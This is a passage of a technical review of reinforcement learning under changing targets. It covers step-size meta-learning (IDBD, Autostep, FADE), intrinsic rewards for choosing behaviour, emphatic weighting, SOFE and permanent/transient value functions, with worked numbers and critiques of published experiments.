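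Bootstrapping introduces an ambiguity that IDBD did not have, because a prediction's target can change even when the reward does not. When an agent learns the corridor from scratch, cell 3's target rises on every pass because cell 4's prediction is still improving. Cell 3's errors are then all positive, as they would be if the reward were rising, and TIDBD raises cell 3's step size in both cases. The larger step size is useful while the predictions are far off, but it has to come down later if the signal is noisy.

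TD learning with large steps can also diverge. *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* derives an upper bound on the step size that prevents this when predictions are weighted sums of features. The bound adapts as learning proceeds, and the paper also tries using it directly as the step size.

### Why Adam does something else

Most neural networks are trained with optimisers that already give each weight its own step size. RMSProp keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's updates by the square root of that average. Adam does the same and adds momentum, a running average of recent gradients. These methods do not necessarily solve the problem of moving targets.

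Degris and colleagues argue that methods such as RMSProp don't optimize step sizes, because they divide by the size of a gradient without checking whether the new step size lowers the error. Their first example has two inputs. The correct weight for one is always 0, and the correct weight for the other has an even chance of switching between −1 and 1 every 20 steps. They ran the learner for a million steps at each combination of step sizes and found that the best pair was 0 for the constant weight and about 0.33 for the other. IDBD moved consistently towards this pair. RMSProp moved both step sizes up or down together, and two of its three runs ended further from the best pair than they began.

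Each weight's gradient is proportional to the error δ times its input x. The error is the same for every weight, and both inputs vary by the same amount, so the average squared gradients are about equal. The two weights differ in whether successive gradients agree in sign, but squaring removes the sign. Adam's momentum keeps the sign but doesn't make up for this, because each gradient still moves the weight by about the full amount, spread over several later steps.

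A larger version has 20 inputs. The correct weight is 0 for 15 of them and either 1 or −1 for the other five. Every 20 steps, one of those five weights changes sign. Adam did slightly worse on this version than ordinary gradient descent with a single step size. IDBD matched an "oracle" learner whose 15 irrelevant weights and their step sizes were fixed at 0 in advance.

In another test, normalisation moved the step size in the wrong direction. The target followed a random walk whose speed changed every 50,000 steps, and the learner observed it with noise of variance 1. When the typical random step rises from 0.1 to 3, the best step size rises from 0.095 to 0.91. But faster drift also causes larger errors and therefore larger gradients, which make RMSProp shrink the step size. Even with the smallest possible errors, RMSProp would divide the step size by about 3 when it should multiply it by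 nearly 10. IDBD tracked the best step size.

That test was easier for IDBD in one respect, because a learner had 50,000 readings to adjust to each new speed of drift. An agent that reaches a goal once every 20 steps would need a million steps to collect as many, and the speed may change well before then.

These results don't show that Adam is a poor optimiser, because Degris and colleagues chose inputs that all have the same scale, which left its normalisation nothing to correct. When scales differ, as in the plant's sensors, normalisation is useful, and plain IDBD handles the differences badly. Degris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and see Autostep as an early attempt.

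### Tracking in a world that does not change

IDBD can also settle on a large step size when the rule that generates the signal never changes. Suppose a signal is always 1 or −1 and switches with a probability of 5% at each step. Its long-run average is 0. If the learner has only one number and must let it converge, the best it can do is 0, for a squared error of 1 on every reading. Repeating the last reading is right 95% of the time and off by 2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 0.2.

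Sutton, Koop and Silver used this kind of temporal coherence in the small stationary problem on which tracking beat every converging algorithm. Their learner could not represent the whole world at once, so it did better by fitting the part it was currently in. When they applied IDBD to this problem, learning the step size had a large long-term effect on performance, but the effect was small on a comparable problem where the learner should converge. This matters for meta-learning research because a converging learner reaches much the same answer with any sensible step size, and the choice mainly changes how long it takes.

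Whether tracking is an improvement depends on what the learner is meant to estimate. The copying learner predicts the next reading five times better than the constant 0 does, but it is off from the long-run average by 1 on every step, whereas the constant matches that average exactly. IDBD minimises the error in predicting the next reading. If the noise in a sensor lasts for several readings, IDBD will raise the step size to follow it, which improves its forecast of the next reading but worsens its estimate of the underlying level.

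### Learning how fast to forget

A weight can also lose old information by shrinking. *Weight decay* multiplies each weight by slightly less than 1 at every update, usually by the same factor for all of them. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, propose a method called FADE that learns a separate decay rate λ for each weight:

w ← (1 − λ) · w + α · δ · x

FADE follows IDBD's derivation. A trace estimates how the weight would differ if the logarithm of λ had been slightly higher, and the next error shows whether that difference would have helped. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and a lower value would have reduced the error. More decay would have lowered the weight, so FADE raises λ.

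Ramesh and colleagues tested FADE on the 20-input task from Degris and colleagues, once without noise and once with noise of variance 1 in the target. The table gives the mean squared error over all 200,000 steps, averaged over ten runs with the best settings for each method:

| Method | No noise | Noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step size | 3.628 | 5.119 |
| One step size, fixed decay | 2.726 | 4.087 |
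| FADE | 1.653 | 3.044 |
| IDBD | 1.486 | 2.937 |
| IDBD, fixed decay | 1.301 | 2.718 |
| IDBD and FADE | 1.246 | 2.646 |

A learner that always predicted 0 would score 5 without noise, so the single step size was not a strong baseline. IDBD beat FADE, as expected on a task designed to demonstrate step-size adaptation. Combining them beat both and cut IDBD's error by 16% without noise and by 10% with it. IDBD with one well-tuned, fixed decay rate achieved about three quarters of that gain, and adapting the decay rates added the rest.

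In a run without noise, the learned rate λ rose to about 0.9 for the irrelevant weights, which nearly erases them at every step. For the five relevant weights it settled near 0.02, close to the rate that can be derived from the task. Every 20 steps a relevant weight has a one-in-five chance of changing sign, so the best guess of its value 20 steps ahead is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its present value, a loss of about 2.5% per step.

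The same reasoning gives a decay rate of 0 for the T-maze's drifting cumulant, which follows a random walk, and for a constant weight whose correct value is 3. The 20-input task suits decay because its irrelevant weights are exactly 0 and its relevant ones average 0 in the long run. In the first two cases, FADE could learn a rate near zero, but it would then add little to IDBD.

### Deep networks

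Both derivations assume that the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. In a neural network, this is true only of the final layer, so Ramesh and colleagues applied FADE there and trained the other layers in the usual way. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton had done the same in 2024 with SwiftTD, a TD method that learns step sizes and guards against overshooting.

In one experiment, a network learned to imitate a second network with 20 outputs. Six outputs never changed, seven changed every 500 steps, and seven changed every 7,500. Over the last 500,000 of two million steps, FADE with plain gradient descent had a mean squared error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0138 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay). FADE learned high decay rates for the fast outputs, low ones for the stable outputs, and intermediate ones for the rest.

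The comparison with AdamW overstates the benefit of learning the decay rates, because AdamW decays every layer and FADE decays only the last. With a single well-chosen fixed rate on only the last layer, the error was 0.0099, so adapting the rates reduced the error by about a quarter rather than half.

The gap between the two gains is even larger in an image task with 47 classes of handwritten characters, where Ramesh and colleagues shuffled all the labels every 2,500 images. Average accuracy was 34% with fixed decay on every layer, 80.1% with fixed decay on the last layer only, and 80.7% with FADE. When 24 of the classes kept their labels and the rest were shuffled, learning the rates helped somewhat more, raising the best accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%. One would expect this, because giving each weight its own rate has little benefit when everything changes together.

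FADE's more dependable benefit was recovering from bad starting values. With the initial rate set far too low, fixed decay on the last layer reached 53% accuracy, while FADE reached 75%. Extending FADE to every layer lowered accuracy to 54% and made the result depend on the starting values again, which suggests that the linear approximation breaks down in the hidden layers.

*MetaOptimize* (2024) is a more general framework that includes IDBD and a related method, hypergradient descent, as special cases. Ramesh and colleagues describe it as tuning settings such as step sizes to reduce a discounted sum of losses over the learner's lifetime, whereas IDBD tunes step sizes to reduce only the next error. In 2024, Degris and colleagues considered practical step-size optimisation for deep networks an open problem. The 2026 results make good progress on the last layer but leave the problem open for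 the layers that learn the features.

### Does meta-learning suit the moving part?

McLeod and colleagues conclude that replay suits the stationary part of their system, the successor features, while "meta-learning works well for the non-stationary components". They tested the claim about replay directly, by adding replay, but did not test the claim about meta-learning as directly. Auto set the step sizes for both the successor features and the cumulant weights, and no T-maze run kept Auto for one while using a constant step size for the other.

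Their evidence against Adam is also thin. They mention that Adam tracked moving targets much less effectively in preliminary experiments, even after they tuned three of its settings, but they give no figures. Experiments by Degris and colleagues make the finding believable by showing a mechanism that would produce it.

The tracking-error formula supports the claim for the cumulant weights. If the agent visits the T-maze's drifting goal and noisy goal once every 20 steps each, the best shared step size gives a total squared error of 2.3. Separate step sizes of 1 for the drifting cumulant and 0.01 for the noisy one cut the total to 0.33. IDBD would move towards such a pair. At a step size of 1, each error is the difference between two successive readings. A high reading of the noisy signal produces a positive error and then usually a negative one, so its step size falls. Successive errors for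 the drifting signal are independent, so its step size has no tendency to change.

By the same argument, learned step sizes could help with the successor features as well as the moving part. In the continuous maze, the correct values of the successor features are fixed, but their targets are noisy because the agent's moves are slightly random. The best step size there starts large and shrinks, and Auto could learn that schedule too. In the grid maze, every move succeeds and the targets contain no noise, so large constant steps should do well and Auto can improve the successor features little.

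McLeod and colleagues also tested their full system on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with only hand-tuned constant step sizes. The agent still gathered better data than one acting at random, so the system doesn't need learned step sizes everywhere. But the two cumulants in that problem were constant, so it is a weak test of tracking.

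There is also a puzzle in the published description of Auto. The printed algorithm changes the logarithm of a step size by

μ · clip(−1, |hδx / n|, 1)

where n is the running estimate of the product's size, μ is the meta step size, and "clip" keeps the middle quantity between the outer two. The vertical bars mean an absolute value, so the change can never be negative. Step sizes could then shrink only by hitting one of the caps, and a noisy signal would raise its step size as readily as a drifting one. In Autostep, as in IDBD, the product keeps its sign.

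The bars are almost certainly a misprint, because a lower limit of −1 has no purpose if the quantity inside can't be negative. The results also suggest a misprint. In some runs the agent chose its own behaviour and sought out places where its weights were changing. With SF-NR it learned to leave the noisy goal for the drifting one. The best initial step size in those runs was 1, and under the printed rule the noisy goal's step size would have stayed at 1. Each visit to that goal would then have changed its weight by 5.6 on average, compared with about 0.4 for the drifting goal after 20 steps away, so the agent should have preferred the noisy goal. Anyone who reimplements Auto from the printed version should remove the bars.

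With the sign restored, Auto adapts quickly. The best meta step size for the fixed behaviour in the grid maze was 0.2, so one visit can change a step size by at most a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. A step size therefore needs at least 23 visits to fall from 1 to 0.01.

### Cumulants that the agent invents

In all these experiments the researchers chose the cumulants. An agent can also use meta-learning to choose them itself, which creates a new source of drift. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019), one network produces the cumulants and discounts for a set of GVFs, and another learns the corresponding predictions. The system adjusts the first network so that learning these predictions improves the agent's performance on its main task. Each adjustment can change the cumulants in every state at once, even if nothing else in the environment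 changes.

This drift is in one way easier to handle than a shrinking food store, because the agent can recompute the cumulant for every stored transition, as PEBBLE does with its learned reward. The agent can also slow the cumulants' drift by using a smaller step size for the network that generates the questions. Discounts are harder to handle because successor features hold only for the discount the agent learned them under. McLeod and colleagues kept their GVFs fixed and expect that discovering questions while learning the answers will further complicate the agent's behaviour.

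## Choosing actions to improve the predictions: rewards and data that shift with learning

A learned step size controls how far a prediction moves when new data arrive, but the agent's actions determine which data arrive. In the T-maze comparisons so far, the agent visited all four goals equally often. This wastes time because the agent can learn the two constant cumulants in a few visits but must keep learning the drifting one.

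McLeod and colleagues also let the agent learn its own behaviour, with no outside reward. This adds two sources of drift. The agent's reward depends on how much it is learning, so the reward changes as the predictions improve. Its behaviour also determines which states it learns from, so the data change whenever the behaviour does.

### A reward that shrinks with success

Choosing actions only by following the target policies doesn't work, and neither does maximising the cumulants. An agent that only follows its target policies may never see some of the states it has to make predictions about. For example, if it starts halfway down a hallway and always moves forward, it learns nothing about the half behind it. An agent that maximises a cumulant that is 1 whenever it touches a wall will stay at the wall and never learn to predict the wall from a distance.

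The most direct reward would be the reduction in prediction error after each action, but computing it requires the correct values, which the agent doesn't have. McLeod and colleagues use the total change in the prediction weights instead. After each step, every GVF learner updates its weights w, and the agent receives the intrinsic reward

R = sum over all GVFs of |new w − old w|

where the bars mean "add up the absolute changes in all the weights". An action that helps several predictions at once earns reward from each. The agent also pays a small penalty on every step, 0.01 in the mazes, so that a place where nothing changes becomes slightly unattractive.

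Suppose a goal has a constant cumulant of 10, the prediction starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The first four visits change the weight by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. These changes are the agent's reward, so the reward shrinks as the agent learns, and its estimate of the reward lags behind. If that estimate starts at 10 and also has a step size of 0.5, it is 1.875 after the fourth visit, six times the 0.3125 that the next visit will yield. McLeod and colleagues point out that an agent could model this downward trend and anticipate it, but they used ordinary tracking for simplicity.

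### Fourteen rewards in a one-state world

The choice of weight change as the reward comes from *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019), which compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a much simpler setting. In that setting, the agent has one state and several actions, as in a bandit problem. Each action gives one reading of one target, and a separate learner predicts each target's mean. The agent tries to keep the average error over all the targets low, but it sees only the reading from the action it chose.

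The main test had four targets: a constant, a drifter whose steps have variance 0.1, and two distractors of pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent should sample everything at first, drop the constant quickly and the distractors somewhat later, and then spend most of its time on the drifter. The agent chose actions with a gradient bandit, which makes an action more likely when its reward is above the recent average and less likely otherwise.

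In this setting the weight change is the step size times the absolute error, which explains when it is a good reward. For targets that the agent reads on every step, the tracking-error formula gives these average weight changes:

| Step sizes | Drifter | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for both | 0.095 | 0.213 |
| 0.03 for both | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 for the drifter, 0.01 for the distractor | 0.146 | 0.008 |

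With a shared step size of 0.25, the agent gets more than twice as much reward from noise as from drift, so it prefers the distractors. With a shared step size of 0.03, it prefers the drifter, but only because the drifter's prediction lags so far behind that its squared error is about seven times as high as at 0.25. The agent needs separate step sizes to both prefer the drifter and predict accurately.

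Linke and colleagues call a learner introspective if it updates less when it can't make progress. Theirs used Autostep, which lowers the step size when errors keep changing sign. Rewarding the agent for weight change led it to the distractors when step sizes were constant. With Autostep, the same reward led it to the drifter and gave the lowest average error of all the rewards, 0.108.

Rewarding weight change also has a theoretical basis. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves a learner's beliefs. If the belief about a target is a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², the surprise is the squared weight change divided by 2σ². Its average over the possible observations equals the expected information gain, provided the learner updates its beliefs correctly. A learner with a constant step size does not, because it keeps revising its estimate long after new readings have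 stopped adding information about the mean.

Some other rewards can compensate for a poor learner. Unexpected Demon Error divides a running average of the error by the error's standard deviation. Positive and negative errors on a noisy target cancel in the average, so this reward favoured the drifter even with constant step sizes, but only with a suitable averaging window. Error Derivative compares the average squared error in two overlapping windows, and only one of the 12 window settings tested led to the right behaviour. Linke and colleagues argue that a system that can detect when a learner is trying to learn noise should use that information to correct the learner, which keeps the reward simple.

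The best rewards differed little. With Autostep, Unexpected Demon Error gave an average error of 0.109, almost the same as weight change. Error Derivative led to nearly uniform sampling and an error of 0.124, so choosing actions well reduced the error by only about 13%, while adding Autostep roughly halved it. Squared error was a bad reward under all conditions, with an average error of 0.292 even with Autostep. Because weight change was only slightly more accurate than the next-best rewards, its main advantage in this test is that it has no settings of its own to tune.

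Weight change depends on units. If one sensor reports in cents and another in dollars, the first produces weight changes 100 times as large for the same event. Autostep doesn't correct this because it normalises only the step size. The targets in these experiments had broadly similar scales, but anyone applying the method to a robot or a water-treatment plant would have to rescale the sensor readings first, or the agent would favour sensors that report larger numbers.

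### Choosing among known policies

In a maze, the agent has to walk to a goal before it can learn anything there, so it needs to predict future intrinsic reward. Because that reward keeps changing, McLeod and colleagues use successor features for this prediction too. The agent already has a set of target policies, one for each GVF. For each policy j it learns successor features ψⱼ, and it fits one list of weights θ that predicts the immediate intrinsic reward. It then picks the action

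μ(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxⱼ [ψⱼ(s, a) · θ]

For every action a and policy j, the agent estimates how much reward would follow if it took a and then followed j. It takes the action from the combination with the highest estimate, then repeats the calculation at the next state. This is *generalised policy improvement* (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction, three moves from a goal on the left and five moves from one on the right, and receives intrinsic reward only for reaching a goal. At a discount of 0.9, the successor features for reaching the left and right goals are 0.81 and 0.656. If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 on the left and 0.3 on the right, the values are 0.41 and 0.20, so it goes left. Once it has learned the left goal's cumulant, the expected reward there has dropped to 0.2, which changes only one number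 in θ. The values are now 0.16 and 0.20, so the agent goes right.

Barreto and colleagues proved that, in every state, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best single policy in the set. The proof assumes exact values and a fixed reward. An agent that uses up its reward by collecting it meets neither condition, so in this system the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its performance.

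### What the agents learned to visit

The main experiment tested every combination of two methods for learning the predictions (SF-NR and Tree-Backup) and two for learning the behaviour (GPI and Expected Sarsa). Expected Sarsa is a standard TD method that learns the value of each action under the agent's own policy. All the agents took a random action 10% of the time, and their value estimates started high so that they would try every goal at least once.

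In the grid maze, the choice of prediction learner mattered most. With SF-NR, both behaviour learners soon favoured the drifting goal, and their total errors were about equal. With Tree-Backup, the errors were much higher, and McLeod and colleagues report that the agent wrongly focused on the distractor, especially under Sarsa. In a master's thesis that covers the same work at greater length, McLeod writes more mildly that the Tree-Backup agents did move towards the drifting goal, but more slowly and less consistently. SF-NR did better in both accounts, but it is unclear from them whether the Tree-Backup agents would have reached the right behaviour with more time.

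Even the SF-NR agent needs many visits to rule out the distractor. Its step sizes started at 1, and at that value noise earns far more reward than drift. If the agent returns to the drifter every 20 steps, the distractor's step size must fall below about 0.09 before the drifter becomes more rewarding. With the best settings for these runs, one visit could lower a step size by at most 4%, so this takes at least 60 visits.

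Tree-Backup probably takes longer because noise at the goal also disturbs the predictions along the path to it. Each noisy reading moves neighbouring predictions by different amounts, so the next walk produces errors as those predictions readjust to each other. Several errors in a row can have the same sign, which keeps the step sizes up and makes the path to the distractor look worth learning about. SF-NR confines the noise to the cumulant weights. McLeod also concludes in the thesis that SF-NR learners are more introspective, but infers this from the goals the agents visited and doesn't report the step sizes.

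In the continuous maze, GPI had clearly lower error than Sarsa. The GPI agent kept returning to the drifter, while the Sarsa agent struggled to learn to do so, even with SF-NR predictions. McLeod and colleagues suggest that eligibility traces, which had let Sarsa keep up in the grid maze, are less effective at spreading changes in the reward when neighbouring positions share weights.

GPI's advantage was clearest in Mountain Car. The agent learned two GVFs, one about reaching a wall on the left hill and one about reaching the top of the higher right hill, which the car can climb only by first rocking back and forth. Over 250,000 steps, both learned behaviours led to better predictions than random actions did. Both often reached the left wall, but only GPI learned to reach the right hilltop reliably, and it had the lowest prediction error.

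GPI had a head start in that comparison, so the result only partly reflects how well the two methods track a changing reward. GPI evaluates actions using the target policies, and one of those could already climb the right hill. McLeod and colleagues had trained it beforehand for 500,000 steps, twice the length of the experiment. Sarsa had to learn the climb with weight change as its only reward. GPI had a similar advantage in the mazes, where the target policies followed the shortest routes to the goals. A fairer test would give Sarsa the same policies as extra options to choose from.

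The maze experiments also don't show how much the agent gained by learning its behaviour. The natural baseline is the fixed behaviour that visited all four goals equally often. But McLeod and colleagues weighted the errors by that behaviour's state visits in one experiment and weighted all states equally in the other, so the two sets of results can't be compared. Mountain Car does have a baseline of random actions, but it is weak because random actions rarely solve the problem.

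### When behaviour changes the right answer

As the agent settles on the drifting goal, it collects more data from some states and less from others. This changes the best weights only when no single set of weights fits every state, as when cells 3 and 4 of the corridor share one value.

This movement also affects the intrinsic reward. Suppose the agent learns that shared value from complete returns and alternates between long stays in cell 3 and cell 4. The value would move between 0.9 and 1, and the agent would earn a reward for each change, although nothing in the corridor had changed and its predictions were no better overall. McLeod and colleagues note that with shared weights the intrinsic reward need not decay to zero. Some of the remaining reward may come from the agent's own movements rather than from anything it can usefully learn.

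One remedy is to reweight the data as if the agent had followed the target policy all along. For each action since the start, the agent divides the target policy's probability of taking that action by the behaviour policy's, as the Critterbot's demons did. It multiplies these ratios together and scales the current update by the product. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the agent doesn't need to know them. The correction stays valid even when the behaviour policy changes at every step, because each ratio uses the behaviour policy in force at the time.

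In practice, the products vary so much that they are almost useless. For the coin-tossing agent learning about a policy that always goes right, each ratio is 2 or 0, so after ten moves the product is 1,024 in one case out of 1,024 and zero in all the others. The average is 1, as it should be, but the agent almost never learns anything, and when it does, the update is enormous. A less strict target policy doesn't help much. If the policy goes right 90% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. After 20 moves, half of them in each direction, the product is about 0.00004, while 20 right moves in a row give more than 127,000.

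### Learning only where it matters

A GVF may not need to be accurate everywhere. The thesis gives the example of a cleaning robot, which gains nothing from predicting the chance of breaking a plate while it is vacuuming. An *interest function* assigns each state and action a nonnegative number for how much the accuracy of a particular prediction matters there. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies the current features by the interest before adding them to the eligibility trace. Where the interest is zero, the agent makes no correction for that state, so the shared weights can better fit the states that matter. The weight changes there also shrink, so the agent has less reason to visit.

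The difficulty is that TD learning uses later predictions as targets for earlier ones. If only cell 1 of the corridor is of interest and the agent corrects only cell 1, its target is 0.9 times a prediction for cell 2 that the agent never learns. *Emphatic weighting* solves this by passing interest forward along the path. It maintains a running quantity

F(t) = ρ(t−1) · γ · F(t−1) + I(t)

where I is the interest in the current state and ρ is the probability ratio for the previous action. The emphasis, which scales the update, is computed from F, the interest and the current ratio. For an agent that always goes right, with an interest of 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, F is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the four cells. Cell 2 therefore gets nearly as much weight as the cell that depends on it.

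This also removes much of the effect of changing behaviour, because the weighting follows the target policy from each state the agent visits. The weighting still depends on the behaviour for the states it starts from, but in return the ratios don't have to cover the agent's whole history. Discounting shrinks old contributions, and each interesting state adds new interest, so one unlikely action doesn't end learning.

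The variance problem is smaller but does not disappear. For the coin-tossing agent, F rises to 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83 as it keeps moving right and drops to 0 after a left move. Averaged over all paths, F is still 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, but the average of F² grows by a factor of 1.62 with every step, so long paths occasionally produce very large updates.

McLeod and colleagues tested both methods in the Open 2D World, a 10-by-10 room with a goal in each corner and the same three kinds of cumulant as the T-maze. The agent started each episode in the centre and moved about half a unit per step. Each GVF had an interest of 1 in the quarter of the room around its goal and 0 elsewhere, and its error was measured only in that quarter. The features were coarse, so the weights could not fit the whole room well.

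Over 30 runs, both plain interest and emphatic weighting led to faster learning and lower final error than no reweighting. Emphatic weighting had a slight advantage early on, but it was unstable enough that McLeod and colleagues had to cap the emphasis, at 1 according to the paper and at 10 according to the thesis.

If the cap was 1, it removed most of the difference between the two methods. Inside a GVF's own quarter, F is always at least 1, so the capped emphasis equals the plain interest whenever the target policy is at least as likely as the behaviour policy to take the agent's action. The room's layout also makes the methods similar. From anywhere in that quarter, the target policy heads for the corner without leaving the quarter, so hardly any interest passes to states outside. The experiment is good evidence for using interest but a weak test of emphatic weighting, which should help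 most when a path leads out of the interesting region and back.

The agent also chose its own behaviour in these runs, and interest changes the intrinsic reward as well as the predictions. The improvement could therefore come from better use of the shared weights, better data, or both. The thesis leaves this question to further work. Running all three methods on one recorded stream of data would settle it.

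### Making the reward stationary

GPI adapts quickly to a changing intrinsic reward but doesn't stop the reward from changing. Later work, mostly on novelty rewards, which also fade with experience, tries to remove the change by showing the agent what the reward depends on. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes an agent that earns β/√N for entering a state it has visited N times, where β is a constant. An agent that sees only its position can't tell why the reward for the same move keeps falling, but if it also sees the visit counts, the reward is a fixed function of what it sees. Giving a clock to the agent whose reward differs between day and night works the same way.

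SOFE adds the counts to the agent's input or, for rewards that don't use counts, another summary. This makes the set of possible inputs much larger, and the method relies on a neural network to generalise across them. In mazes with no outside reward, agents with SOFE generally explored more of the map than agents given the same reward without the counts. SOFE even helped agents with recurrent networks, which could in principle have learned to keep the counts themselves.

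They also compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and a separate one to earn outside reward. The test was DeepSea, a task with one hard-to-find reward that gets harder as the grid grows. These are the average scores with three standard learning algorithms:

| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
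| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DeRL with A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better on the harder versions. This is true of DQN, which replays stored transitions. With A2C and PPO, which learn from fresh data, neither method has a consistent advantage, and both methods almost always fail at size 30. A replayed novelty reward goes out of date like any other stored reward unless the counts that determine it are stored too, which may be why DQN gained the most.

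The problem remains open for many other novelty rewards. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) proposes a reward that depends on what the agent has already seen in the current episode, and lists as a limitation that value estimates based only on the current state may be biased. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) argues that when an agent can't observe the full state, novelty depends on the agent's history, which a recurrent network can only approximate. The choice of novelty reward and the choice of memory therefore affect each other.

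A reward based on weight change is harder to make stationary than one based on a count, because it depends on every prediction weight and step size, and on the current values of the cumulants, which the agent can't see until it visits the goals. In the T-maze, though, the time since the last visit and the current step size for each goal, eight numbers in all, might be enough for the agent to anticipate much of its reward. At a step size of 1, for example, the expected weight change at the drifter after k steps away is about 0.08 × √k, or 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.8 after 100. The agent could then learn to leave the drifter alone for a while and come back when there is more to learn. Neither group tested this.

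A stationary reward need not be constant. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that intrinsic rewards that never fade can make an agent keep exploring what it already understands and can bias its final policy. The reward should fade to zero for a constant cumulant but not for a drifting one. SOFE makes this pattern predictable without changing it.

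A predictable reward also does not necessarily lead to useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small constructed task in which the agent can begin with an inspection. The reward is a count bonus, and the agent can use its entire history to choose actions, so nothing about the reward is hidden from it. The paper proves that for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the maximum total bonus skips the inspection.

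## Permanent and transient value functions

SF-NR splits a prediction by cause, with successor features for how the agent moves and cumulant weights for what it finds. This works only if the designer knows in advance which part will change. Another option is to split the prediction by time scale, as Anand and Precup (2023) did with two value functions in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The *permanent* value function learns slowly from everything the agent experiences. The *transient* value function quickly learns a correction for present conditions, then fades. The same learning rules apply whether the rewards or the transitions change.

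The design follows a theory of memory in which the hippocampus rapidly stores recent events and the neocortex slowly learns what they have in common. Silver, Sutton and Müller had used permanent and transient memories in a 2008 Go program, but with features and update rules specific to Go.

### A slow estimate and a fast correction

In the simplest version, the agent faces a sequence of *tasks*, which are stretches of time in which the environment stays the same, and it can tell when one ends. Its prediction for a state is the sum of a permanent part P and a transient part T:

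V(s) = P(s) + T(s)

During a task, P stays fixed. After each move from s to s′, the agent computes the usual TD error from the full prediction V but corrects only T:

T(s) ← T(s) + a · [C + γV(s′) − V(s)]

When the task ends, the agent goes back through the states it visited and moves P a small step b towards the full prediction:

P(s) ← P(s) + b · [V(s) − P(s)]

It then resets T to zero. These are the rules for a table, and a neural network uses the gradient versions.

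Suppose the reward at the corridor's goal alternates weekly between 1 and 0, and b is 0.1. At the start of a week with reward 1, P is 0.5 for cell 4. T rises from 0 towards 0.5, which brings V close to 1. At the end of the week, P moves to 0.55 and T returns to 0. The next week, T falls towards −0.55, and P moves back to 0.495 at the end of the week. In the long run, P swings between about 0.47 and 0.53, close to the average value of 0.5.

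The buffer for the slow update stores states, and also actions if the agent is learning to choose them, but no rewards. The target V(s) comes from the agent's current estimates, so it doesn't go out of date as stored rewards do. However, in the neural-network version, the transient network also trains on an ordinary replay buffer, which contains rewards.

Anand and Precup prove for the tabular case that T converges within one task to the true value minus P, so the full prediction converges to the true value. They also prove that P converges to the average of the true values over all tasks if each task is an independent random draw from a fixed set and b shrinks at a suitable rate. Of all fixed starting points, this average has the lowest expected squared error on a new task.

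A third result is that, within a task, the full prediction is exactly what ordinary TD learning would produce if it started from P. The method therefore gives the agent a better starting point but does not help it track changes any faster. If the reward at the goal changes, one-step TD still needs four passes to propagate the change back to cell 1, while SF-NR needs one.

### When the average is the better starting point

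Whether P is a good starting point depends on how similar successive tasks are. Let m be the average of a state's true value over tasks, σ² its variance, and ρ the correlation between the value in one task and the value in the next. An agent that starts each task from m has an expected squared error of σ². An agent that carries over its last estimate v, when the new value is v′, has an expected squared error of

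E(v′ − v)² = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

The two are equal at ρ = 0.5. The average is better below that and the last estimate is better above it.

The agent could also keep a fraction λ of T when the task changes. If P has reached m and T has learned v − m, the agent starts from m + λ(v − m), and its expected squared error is (1 + λ² − 2λρ)σ². This is lowest at λ = ρ, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ². The table gives the errors as multiples of σ²:

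| Correlation ρ | Start from the average (λ = 0) | Carry over the last estimate (λ = 1) | Best λ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

A full reset of T is best only when successive tasks are unrelated or opposed. Anand and Precup prove that their method has a tighter error bound than TD learning early in a new task, but they assume independent tasks, which makes ρ zero. The permanent average then starts with half the squared error of TD learning, on average over tasks. Both bounds shrink at the same rate, so the advantage comes from the lower starting error. In cell 4, with a = 0.1, each visit removes 19% of the squared error, so TD learning needs about three visits to reach the error that the permanent average starts with.

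A cumulant that follows a random walk has no fixed average for P to learn. If the learner starts each task from its last estimate, its expected squared error at the start is only the variance of the walk's movement between tasks. If P keeps a constant step size of 0.1, it tracks the walk slowly, and by the tracking-error formula, starting from P gives 5.3 times that error. If the step size b shrinks, as the convergence proof requires, P falls further behind over time. The drifting goal in the T-maze would therefore be a bad case for this method. Anand and Precup note that their analysis covers only environments that stay fixed for some time between changes, and they leave continuous change, such as wear in a robot's parts, to future work.

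### Prediction in a room with four goals

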